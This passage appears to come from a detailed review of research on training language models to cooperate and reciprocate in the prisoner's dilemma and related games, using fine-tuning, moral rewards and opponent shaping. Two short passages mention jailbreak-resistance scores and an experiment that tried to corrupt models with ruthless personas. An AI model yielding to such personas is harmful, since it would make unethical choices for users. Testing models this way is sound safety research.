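As second player, the self-interested agent defects whether the first player cooperates (90 is more than 81) or defects (38 is more than 34). As first player, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. The training answer is therefore 1|0|0.

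The moral formula gives a different answer for the same payoffs. The agent has a 50% chance of being either player, and there are eight possible strategies. These are four of them, including the best:

| Strategy | Expected payoff against a typical person | Expected payoff if both players used it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0\|0\|0 | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |
| 1\|0\|0 | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| 1\|1\|1 | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
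| 1\|1\|0 | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The moral agent's answer is 1|1|0, which is also what a tit-for-tat player would choose. But the agent defects after a defection because this makes the self-interested half of the formula higher (38 rather than 34), not to retaliate. The third number doesn't affect the moral half, because if both players cooperate first, neither ever has to respond to a defection.

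### Training on 400 examples

Each agent's training set had 400 examples, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs between 0 and 100. The researchers chose 80% of the examples so that other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer. Each example gave the agent's goals, the game, a written calculation and the answer.

The published template for the moral agent's calculation has an error in the step for responding to a defection. Following it literally would give 1|1|1 in the example above. But the trained model almost never cooperated after a defection with similar payoffs, so the answers it trained on were probably correct.

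The researchers then repeated the original tests. The models had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room to write out a calculation.

| Decision | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 0% | 6% |
| Trust Game: invest | 100% | 99% |
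| Trust Game: return a share | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum Game: offer an equal split | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum Game: accept an unequal split | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested agent answered 1|0|0 for all six sets of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the best choice for only one of the six sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set included too many examples in which cooperating first was right. The model seems to have learned a common answer rather than the calculation behind it, so it was as insensitive to payoffs as GPT-4o had been.

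Its behaviour in the other two games wasn't self-interested either. In the Trust Game, it returned money 55% of the time, whereas a self-interested player never would. In the most unequal version of the Ultimatum Game, it always rejected the offer, even though accepting earned 15 points and rejecting earned 10.

The moral agent followed its formula well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Ultimatum Game. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would propose the unequal split and accept any offer. The trained agent always proposed the equal split and accepted the most unequal offer only 2% of the time.

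The researchers also estimated which preferences would best explain each model's choices. The moral agent's estimated κ was 0.41, close to the target of 0.5 and well above GPT-4o's 0.05. But the self-interested agent's estimate also rose, to 0.17, although its target was 0. The moral agent kept most of GPT-4o's apparent guilt about earning more than the other player (0.44, down from 0.61), although its formula has no term for guilt.

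### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on questions about self-driving cars and on setting prices. In the car scenarios, 20 pedestrians are in the road, and the car can save either them or its passengers. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would save the most lives.

| Model | Travelling with a family member | Travelling with a coworker |
|---|---|---|
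| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Self-interested agent | 20 | 88 |
| Moral agent | 66 | 67 |

A self-interested buyer should want a car that protects its passengers, but the self-interested agent rated its chance of buying one at 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. The paper nonetheless presents the agent's drop in ratings as a sign of self-interest. The moral agent's steady ratings fit its formula, but they are also close to those of GPT-4o, which had no such training.

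In the pricing test, two copies of a model set prices as competing firms for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting profits, and the other encouraged aggressive pricing.

| Model | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
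| Moral agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agent charged 1.44, which is below the competitive price. Lu and colleagues describe this as consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies a price well above the competitive one. The formula counts only the firm's own payoff, not the customers', and gives half the weight to what the firm would earn if both firms charged the same price. That payoff is highest at 1.93, so with the paper's demand function, two such firms would settle at about 1.71. Under the profit prompt, the self-interested agent (1.73) came closer to this price than the moral agent did (1.64). The low prices may be good for customers, but they aren't evidence that the model learned the intended preference.

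The pricing test is also the only one in the paper where an agent could respond to a partner's past behaviour. The moral agent tended to settle on a price and rarely change it. When the two trained agents competed under the profit prompt, the self-interested one charged slightly less on average (1.66 against 1.68). At those prices, it would earn about 7% more than the moral agent.

The one large effect outside games was on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. The score on a test of this resistance rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. The paper doesn't explain why examples of the prisoner's dilemma would have this effect. Accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed.

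### Did it learn reciprocity or a fixed preference?

The moral agent's reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, p − q, was 0.83. This looks impressive, but GPT-4o had scored 0.96 with no training.

The payoffs T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10 clearly distinguish reciprocity from the Kantian preference. The two players earn 100 in total if only one defects, but 90 if both cooperate. The strategy that scores highest under the moral formula is 0|0|1, narrowly ahead of 1|0|0. An agent playing 0|0|1 defects first, defects against a partner who has cooperated, and cooperates with one who has defected.

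The researchers also trained a version of the moral agent without the cues about its identity. This version had learned its formula correctly, so it always defected after cooperation and always cooperated after defection, which gave it a reciprocity of −1, the lowest possible score. The main version cooperated 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% after defection. Lu and colleagues say that the identity cues made little difference, but with these payoffs the cues changed the rate of cooperation on the first move from 90% to zero.

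The underlying problem is that the formula includes beliefs about how people in general behave, but not how this partner has treated the agent. A repeated game would distinguish an agent that follows the formula from one that reciprocates. Suppose the model moves second in the last of ten rounds, and its partner has just cooperated. In one version, the partner also cooperated in the first nine rounds, and in the other it defected in all nine. The model knows the partner's current move and no rounds remain, so an agent with fixed beliefs and a Kantian preference should make the same choice in both versions. A reciprocator should be more willing to cooperate with the partner that cooperated in the earlier rounds.

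The model's own past moves would have to be identical in the two versions, since models tend to repeat themselves. Han and colleagues warn against the common mistake of comparing how often a player cooperates after being exploited with how often it cooperates after exploiting its partner. Both players' last moves differ between these situations, so the comparison mixes reciprocity with the player's tendency to repeat its own last move.

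A second test would make retaliation lower the player's own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating, so self-interest alone can look like retaliation. If the payoffs changed so that cooperating with a defector earned more than defecting (S higher than P), a self-interested player would cooperate. A player who still defected would be giving up points to punish.

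Either test should include the original GPT-4o. In Affonso's repeated games, it cooperated after 67.2% of its partners' cooperative moves and 18.3% of their defections. The difference between these rates gives a reciprocity score of 0.49. Training would have taught reciprocity only if the trained model scored higher than the original in the same games.

### Training on cooperative reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't make models more cooperative in general. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models after pretraining, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players could pay to help each other and could see 40 past rounds, cooperation was about 54% after pretraining, 14% after supervised fine-tuning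 and 10% after the further training.

The 54% may not represent real cooperation, because it hardly changed with the payoffs and a model choosing at random would score 50%. But the later models also cooperated less when they saw more past rounds. Increasing the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered average cooperation across six games by about 1 point after pretraining, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage.

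*The Memory Curse* tried to reverse this decline with different examples. The researchers collected reasoning from a public goods game, kept only passages that focused on long-term consequences, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. When the model could see 80 past rounds, cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in four games, three of which weren't in the training data. It reached nearly 100% in the prisoner's dilemma.

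The researchers selected the passages for their reasoning rather than the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model could therefore have learned to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. Games between copies of the same model can't show which it learned, because once every copy cooperates there is no defection to respond to.

The training may even have reduced reciprocity. In other models, replacing the real history with an invented record of cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation, which suggests that they had cooperated less partly in response to past defections. If so, the training could have worked by making Mistral ignore such defections.

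In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed retaliation from the training data. In their game, two teams of five play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the members of each team discuss every move and then vote. They had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games against nine types of opponent. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave a principled reason, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded any retaliatory reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples.

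Adding one trained model to a team with four untrained ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios not used in training. Most of the increase came from persuasion. When the trained model could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated only 38% of the time.

The effect also carried over to a simulation in which 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive. All of them were prompted to exploit others. Trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents.

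This is good evidence that examples can teach a model to cooperate and to persuade others to do the same. But the model learns to cooperate unconditionally, which can lose it many points. In each round, both teams gain 3 points if they both cooperate and lose 3 if they both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds count extra, so the game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates loses 150 points, twice what it would lose by always defecting. Hsing and colleagues' measure of welfare adds the two teams' points, so when one team exploits the other, the gain and the loss cancel out.

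### Training on human choices

Another option is to train a model on what people actually did. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of records from psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Later projects added other kinds of data, including the behavioural science literature (Be.FM), large surveys (Socrates) and social media posts (HumanLLM).

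These models are meant to predict people's behavior, which is different from learning a norm. A model that perfectly matched the people in Lu and colleagues' comparison would cooperate 31% of the time after cooperation and 6% after defection, making it much less reciprocal than GPT-4o. An average can also hide differences between people. If 31% of people always returned cooperation and the rest never did, a model trained on the pooled records might return it 31% of the time, unlike any of those people.

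Training on human data would usually make a model less cooperative, too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several small models not trained on such data cooperated more than 80% of the time.

It also isn't clear how far imitation carries over to new situations. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which fine-tuning failed to make models respond like people in a simple game about requesting money. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone interpreting a fine-tuned model's performance has to examine its training data closely. A model that predicts human reciprocity may have been trained on very similar games.

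### Examples of reciprocity itself

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat and then measured p and q against unfamiliar partners. The training data would be easy to generate, because a short program can produce the correct move for any history of play.

Supervised training can in principle teach a model to forgive at a chosen rate, because it pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its examples. With the usual payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, the limit on forgiveness is about 26%, so the developer would make cooperation the right answer in roughly a quarter of the examples where the other player has just defected. The prompts would have to state the chance of another round, and the forgiveness rate would have to be lower in shorter games.

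The examples should also include many histories in which the two players made different moves in the last round. If their moves usually matched, a model could give the right answers by repeating its own last move.

*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) describes a way to test whether what a model learns from one game carries over to others. It trains a model on the game-theoretic solutions to one game, then measures how much closer training brings it to the solutions of games it hasn't seen. A test of reciprocity would use the chosen p and q as the target instead, and the new games would need partners who defect and later return to cooperation.

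## Can a model be taught a norm by rewarding it?

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of the right answers. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning and score the moves the model chooses. The score can be the points the model wins in the game, a reward for obeying a norm, or both. Researchers call the norm reward intrinsic because it doesn't come from the game.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this approach by rewarding a small model for following a norm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper presents it as an alternative to training on human raters' preferences, which leaves the model's values implicit. With an intrinsic reward, anyone can see from the formula what the training favours.

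The model learned to do what each reward paid for. It is much less clear that it learned a norm it could apply elsewhere.

### Two moral rewards

Defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of the usual 5. The other payoffs were unchanged at 3, 1 and 0.

The first moral reward comes from deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule. The rule here was "do not defect against a cooperator":

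deontological reward = −ξ if the model defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round; otherwise 0

The researchers set the penalty, ξ, to 3. The reward therefore depends on the partner's last move and the model's present one:

| | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Model defects | −3 | 0 |

The second comes from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on everyone's welfare:

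utilitarian reward = the model's payoff + its partner's payoff

This one depends on what both players do in the present round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Model defects | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The deontological rule covers only half of reciprocity. A model loses points for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but gains nothing by retaliating against a defector. The reward therefore pushes p (the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates) towards 1 but does not directly affect q (the probability of cooperating after the partner defects, or forgiveness). Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat all get a perfect score. Grim trigger loses points because it keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation.

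The utilitarian reward involves no reciprocity. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so the best policy is to always cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game's payoffs alone and on the payoffs combined with the deontological penalty. The next table shows which move is better under each reward, counting only the present round, and by how much.

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Best policy (p, q) |
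|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 | (0, 0) |
| Deontological | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference | (1, anything) |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 | (1, 1) |
| Game payoff + deontological | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 | (1, 0) |

The best policy under the combined reward is tit-for-tat. The penalty discourages defecting against cooperators, while the usual gain from defecting still encourages retaliation against defectors. This holds for any penalty greater than 1, the amount a player gains by defecting in one round.

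### How the training worked

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google with 2 billion parameters. Tennant and colleagues chose a small model partly because many of the agents that people run on their own devices will be small. Training went like this:

1. A program made up a previous round at random and put it in a prompt, together with the table of payoffs. The prompt called the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect) and never named the game.
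2. The model answered with one of the two labels and no explanation. Any other answer cost it 6 points.
3. The program scored the move and wrote both players' moves into the next prompt, which showed only that one round of history.
4. After five rounds against a fixed opponent, or three against another learning model, the program adjusted the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

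Each model trained for 1,000 episodes, each a single pass through these steps, for a total of about 5,000 moves against a fixed opponent. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes a model in small steps, and added a penalty to discourage the model from drifting too far from its original output. The number of parameters trained was equal to about 5% of the model's total, and the training fitted on a single graphics processor. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

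The main fixed opponent was tit-for-tat, chosen as a "teacher" of retaliation and cooperation. Models also trained against opponents that played randomly, always cooperated, or always defected.

The prompt ended by asking which action the model would take to get the highest possible score, so the moral rewards trained the model to answer a question about points by cooperating. That is good advice over several rounds with tit-for-tat, but in a single round it is the wrong answer for a user who wants to know the highest-scoring move.

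### What the models learned

Against tit-for-tat, the results followed the table of best policies closely.

When rewarded with the game payoff, the model learned to defect. Tennant and colleagues wrongly describe this as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy. In a repeated game, the model could gain by cooperating. Over five rounds with a tit-for-tat partner who starts by cooperating, constant cooperation earns 15 points and constant defection earns 8. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is better once the chance of another round reaches one-third.

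So the "selfish" model served its own interests poorly, probably because the reward for each move covered only that round. A cooperative move got no credit for the cooperation it brought in the next round.

The deontological model soon avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, even though cooperating and defecting earned it the same reward after its opponent had defected. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent.

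With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against a cooperator. This is roughly what tit-for-tat would produce. When two tit-for-tat players start from a random previous round, they keep cooperating if both had cooperated, keep defecting if both had defected, and otherwise take turns defecting. The average is 50% cooperation.

When two models learned together, the game-payoff and deontological models behaved much as they had against tit-for-tat, but the utilitarian and combined-reward models defected slightly more.

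### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues tested whether moral rewards could correct a model that had already learned to be selfish. They trained models on the game payoff for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards for another 500.

Cooperation recovered, both against tit-for-tat and between two learning models, but it didn't reach the level of models trained on a moral reward from the start. Those models had twice as many episodes of moral training, which may explain the gap. The rewards of the model that switched to the utilitarian formula varied a lot between runs. In later tests, the retrained models played much like those that had never been trained to be selfish.

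This is encouraging, but the case was easy because the model had been learning the selfish strategy for only 500 episodes, and the prompts used to teach it could be reused to reverse it. Tennant and colleagues also define "unlearning" as a change in the model's priorities, not the removal of knowledge. That leaves open whether a different prompt could bring the old strategy back.

### Does the norm carry over to other games?

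Tennant and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that some of the moral strategies generalise. They tested the models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other two-player games:

- **Stag Hunt:** both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky.
- **Chicken:** defecting pays against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result.
- **Bach or Stravinsky:** the players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.
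- **Defective Coordination:** the players do best together when both defect.

Each trained model played ten episodes of five rounds in each game against an opponent that moved at random. The moves had new labels, "action3" for cooperate and "action4" for defect. The researchers measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward a player could have earned minus the moral reward it earned.

The deontological models had very little regret under their own rule in all five games. They almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated. The utilitarian models did better than most others on the utilitarian measure, but they cooperated almost every time in every game. That lowered the two players' total in Defective Coordination, where defecting helps both players.

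In slides for a conference talk, Tennant and colleagues conclude that norm-based policies generalise better than utilitarian ones. But the deontological measure is less demanding than the utilitarian one, because a player who cooperates every time has zero deontological regret in any game. The utilitarian models scored about as well on it as the deontological models did. Low deontological regret therefore doesn't show whether a player follows the rule or has learned to pick the same action regardless.

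The utilitarian models' failure in Defective Coordination isn't surprising either. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gave the higher total, so training on it couldn't have taught them to compare totals.

The deontological models' success in that game is odd. "Do not defect against a cooperator" is a good rule when cooperating helps the other player. But in Defective Coordination, both players gain most by choosing the action labelled as defection, so a model that answers "cooperation" with "cooperation" keeps both from the best result. Someone who understood the norm as returning help would check the payoffs to see which action helps.

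The test games were also very similar to the training game. All five had two players, two actions and a table of four outcomes, and the prompts used the same format with different numbers. In both sets of labels, the lower number meant cooperate, so a model could have treated "action3" as a new name for "action1".

Tennant and colleagues tested this by returning to the training labels but swapping their meanings, and the models' behaviour changed. They conclude that the models had learned what the two labels meant and couldn't reason about them in reverse. A model that chose its moves from the payoff table would have switched labels easily.

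Tennant and colleagues also removed the payoffs. One prompt told the model only that it was playing a game with another agent, that the agent had chosen "action3" last time, and that the model must now choose "action3" or "action4". The trained models tended to respond as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers describe this as consistent with the learned values. But without payoffs, there is no way to tell which action helps the other player, so a model that repeats its partner's choice is copying. The researchers' measure of reciprocity, choosing the action that the opponent chose last time, can't distinguish reciprocity from copying.

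An and Du (2025) raise a similar objection in *MoralReason*, arguing that the amount of training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model generalised. In their talk, Tennant and colleagues suggest training on more varied prompts and games, which would address part of the problem.

### How would the models fare against a persistent defector?

All the published transfer tests used an opponent that plays at random, so it doesn't exploit a generous player or respond to a firm one. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of models in morally charged games, cites earlier research that raises the concern that moral training can make models easier to exploit. The policies that Tennant and colleagues report are enough to work out roughly what would happen against other opponents.

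Against a partner who always defects, a player with forgiveness rate q earns an average of 1 − q points a round, and the defector earns 1 + 3q. The utilitarian model almost always cooperates, so it would earn close to 0 and the defector close to 4. More training against such a partner would make this worse, because when the partner defects, the utilitarian reward is 4 if the model cooperates and 2 if it doesn't.

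The deontological model is harder to predict. It came to favor cooperation during training, but in the transfer tests it mostly defected after the opponent had defected. If "mostly" means more than half the time, q is below 0.5, and a persistent defector would earn less than 2.5 points a round. Cooperating with the same model would earn nearly 3. With these payoffs, persistent defection earns more than cooperation only when q is above two-thirds, so this model could probably resist exploitation in a long game.

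However, the deontological reward couldn't have directly taught the model to retaliate, because it is 0 for either move after the opponent defects. The retaliation must have either been present before training or emerged as a by-product of learning something else. Training the model against an opponent that always defects wouldn't help, because every move after the first round would earn the same reward.

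These models also could not tell a persistent defector from a cooperative partner who had defected once, because the prompt contained only the last round, in which the two look identical.

### Larger models and text scenarios

Later work has moved beyond a 2-billion-parameter model and two-by-two games, though little of it measures reciprocity.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) applied similar rewards to Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The models played up to 200 episodes against a tit-for-tat opponent, and one version earned the game's payoffs plus a score for moral actions. Singh then gave the models written scenarios, such as whether to sell medicine to a poor family or serve an impatient rich customer, and tried to corrupt them with ruthless personas.

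In the 27-billion-parameter model, the personas raised the score for unethical choices, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.162 before training and 0.032 after moral training. After training on game payoffs alone, they still raised it by 0.153, so the moral part of the reward mattered, not just practice at the game. Moral training also lowered the same model's accuracy on 200 ordinary questions about right and wrong from 78% to 66.5%, while the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly, from 81% to 83%.

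Rewards earned in a simple game can change what a larger model does in a text scenario. But this is mainly evidence about resisting bad instructions, since without a persona the 27-billion-parameter model's score improved only from 0.048 to 0.035. Singh also compares these results with figures for a 2-billion-parameter model under attack and credits those figures to Tennant and colleagues. Their paper contains no such experiment, so the apparent trend with size is unreliable.

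An and Du rewarded Qwen-3-4B for its answers to moral dilemmas instead of its play in games. They used 680 scenarios, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics standpoints and chose an action for each. The reward depended on both Qwen's decision and its reasoning.

On scenarios that weren't in the training data, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The size of these gains depends on how An and Du calculated the score. They used a softmax, a formula that converts the three frameworks' raw scores into shares adding up to 1. It has a "temperature" setting, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between scores. At a temperature of 1, the largest possible change would have been about 0.42, so they must have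 used a much lower temperature, which makes modest changes in behaviour look large.

The model may also have learned to prefer the first action. In the test scenarios, that action was the deontological choice 74.7% of the time, so this preference alone would often give the right answer. The first action was the utilitarian choice 58.5% of the time, so this explanation is weaker for utilitarianism. These dilemmas have no partner whose past behaviour matters, so they can't teach or test reciprocity.

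The most relevant follow-up, *Pedagogical Games*, tests which games produce moral behaviour that carries over to other settings. The researchers fine-tuned models on purely numerical games, with no moral language, and then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game. Training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, did not carry over. The difficulty of the game also had to suit the model's ability.

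One possible explanation is that two-player games, though the simplest for studying reciprocity, teach it poorly because a model can solve them with a shortcut. It can satisfy the deontological reward by checking a single word in the prompt or by always giving the same answer. In a group, the right move may depend on several people's contributions, which could force the model to learn something more general.

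It also fits poorly with Singh's results, which came from a two-player game. But the two studies measured different things, and resisting a ruthless persona may be easier than choosing well in an unfamiliar environment.

### Rewarding the other half

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists simplicity and inflexibility among the weaknesses of intrinsic rewards, and proposes combining these rewards with reward models learned from human preferences. The intrinsic rewards also require different information. Calculating the utilitarian reward requires knowing what both players gained, which is often impossible outside a game. The deontological penalty requires knowing only the other player's last move, but someone must be able to tell which moves count as cooperation.

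Adding retaliation to a reward is easy, as the combined version shows. Forgiveness is harder. Suppose a developer gives a model one score for cooperating after a defection and another for defecting. The model's average reward is

q × (score for cooperating) + (1 − q) × (score for defecting)

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at q = 0 or q = 1 unless the two scores are equal, in which case q does not affect the reward. Leaving aside the penalty that keeps a model near its original behaviour, scoring moves one at a time therefore pushes the model towards forgiving every defection or none, whereas generous tit-for-tat needs a q between 0 and 1.

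A developer could get around this by scoring the forgiveness rate over many rounds, for example by penalising its distance from a target. Each update would need many more than five moves, since five rounds might contain only two or three defections to forgive. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* explores another option, which is to leave the norm out of the reward and train the model to account for how other players learn.

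## Can a model learn reciprocity from playing?

Tennant and colleagues wrote a moral rule into the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues rewarded models only with the points they won, but changed the training rule to account for how each player's moves affect the other player. In most runs, this produced models that cooperated with cooperators and stopped cooperating with defectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards produced models that defected.

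### Why self-play ends in greed

In self-play, a model plays against a copy of itself and both learn from the result. Piche and colleagues first did this with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way of training language models. The two copies play the same game several times. If a player scores more from a given round onwards than in the other games, its move in that round has a positive "advantage", and training makes the move more likely, while a negative advantage makes it less likely.

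This credits a move with later points as well as immediate ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round counted for 0.9 as much as the one before it, so a cooperative move could earn credit for later cooperation, but only if the partner responded to it. The condition for cooperating from the section on reasoning, 3wr ≥ x + 1, gives a rough idea of how strong that response must be. With w = 0.9 and a partner who is about to cooperate (x = 1), the partner's reciprocity, r, must be at least 0.74. If the copies respond to each other less than that, defecting scores higher and both learn to defect more. Once they mostly defect, a cooperative move rarely gets a cooperative reply, so training rarely reinforces cooperation.

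Piche and colleagues saw this in small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At first, all of them averaged more points in the prisoner's dilemma than mutual defection gives, but their averages drifted down to that level. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two Gemma-2-2b-it models against each other with a different algorithm, and each ended at 1 point a round.

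Self-play can also fail to teach any response to the other player. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to act as two competing firms that set prices. Keeping prices high is the cooperative move in this game, although customers pay for it. To test a trained pair, they copied a running game and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single round. After self-play, the other firm's prices were the same in both versions. The model had learned to add a fixed markup to its costs, whatever its rival did. Its rival had never systematically undercut it, so nothing in self-play taught it to respond.

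### Taking the other player's learning into account

Opponent shaping means choosing your moves partly for their effect on what the other player learns to do. The first such method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), calculates how the opponent's next training update would change in response to your own. Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

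Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a version that needs much less computation. They assume that the opponent is learning to maximise its own score and that it chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. You can then influence your opponent by changing what its actions lead to. If it did something in round 3 that helped you, you can get it to do that more often by acting in ways that raise its score in later rounds. If it hurt you, you can discourage that by acting in ways that lower its score.

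This is close to the norm of reciprocity, but it follows from self-interest. In Advantage Alignment, the credit for a move in round t is

A(t) + β · γ · B(t) · [γ·A(t − 1) + γ²·A(t − 2) + …]

- A(t) is the model's own advantage in the present round. Ordinary training uses only this part.
- The bracket adds up the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive if the game has been going well for the model and negative if it has been going badly.
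- B(t) is the other player's advantage in the present round, which shows whether things turned out well for them.
- γ is the discount on other rounds, 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At 0, the method is the same as ordinary training.

Suppose that cooperating in the present round lowers the model's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and that defecting does the opposite. If the model's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With β = 0.5, the setting for the prisoner's dilemma, the added term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71 ≈ 1.54.

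| Last two rounds | Present move | Ordinary credit | Added term | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+1, +1) | Cooperate | −1 | +1.54 | +0.54 |
| Good (+1, +1) | Defect | +1 | −1.54 | −0.54 |
| Bad (−1, −1) | Cooperate | −1 | −1.54 | −2.54 |
| Bad (−1, −1) | Defect | +1 | +1.54 | +2.54 |

Training makes cooperation more likely after a good run, even though cooperating reduces the model's own payoff. After a bad run, it favours defection more strongly than ordinary training would. Duque and colleagues found that, in small neural networks, the method produced play much like tit-for-tat.

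Although nobody states a norm or rewards the model for following one, the training rule builds in something very like reciprocity, so a model trained this way hasn't discovered reciprocity on its own.

The added term also responds to the model's results, not directly to how its partner behaved. A model that did badly through bad luck would learn to punish an innocent partner. Piche and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only games that share the same random events. (The advantage for an earlier round also includes points from the rounds after it, so the bracket is only a rough record of past treatment.)

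If β, the weight on the added term, is too small, the models turn greedy, and if it is too large, they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the game.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. But two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium too, so the term can't end permanent defection, though it can prevent it.

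### Three games

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each of three games, with a different random seed each time. Every game had ten rounds. The opponent was the current model in half of the training games and an older version in the other half.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and left out the game's name.

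In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each player values each type of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both players know all the values. They request a quantity of each type at the same time. If their requests for a type add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the requests, so two players who both ask for ten get five each.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins without knowing what the coins are worth to each other. Each player is dealt a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, in which they can lie, and then ask for coins. The game reveals the hands and the requests before the next round, so a player who lied can be caught.

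The best joint plan in Trust-and-Split is to be honest and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand. A greedy player asks for all ten coins every time. Each player has the winning hand half the time on average, so the rules give these average payoffs per round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 25 |
| You are greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

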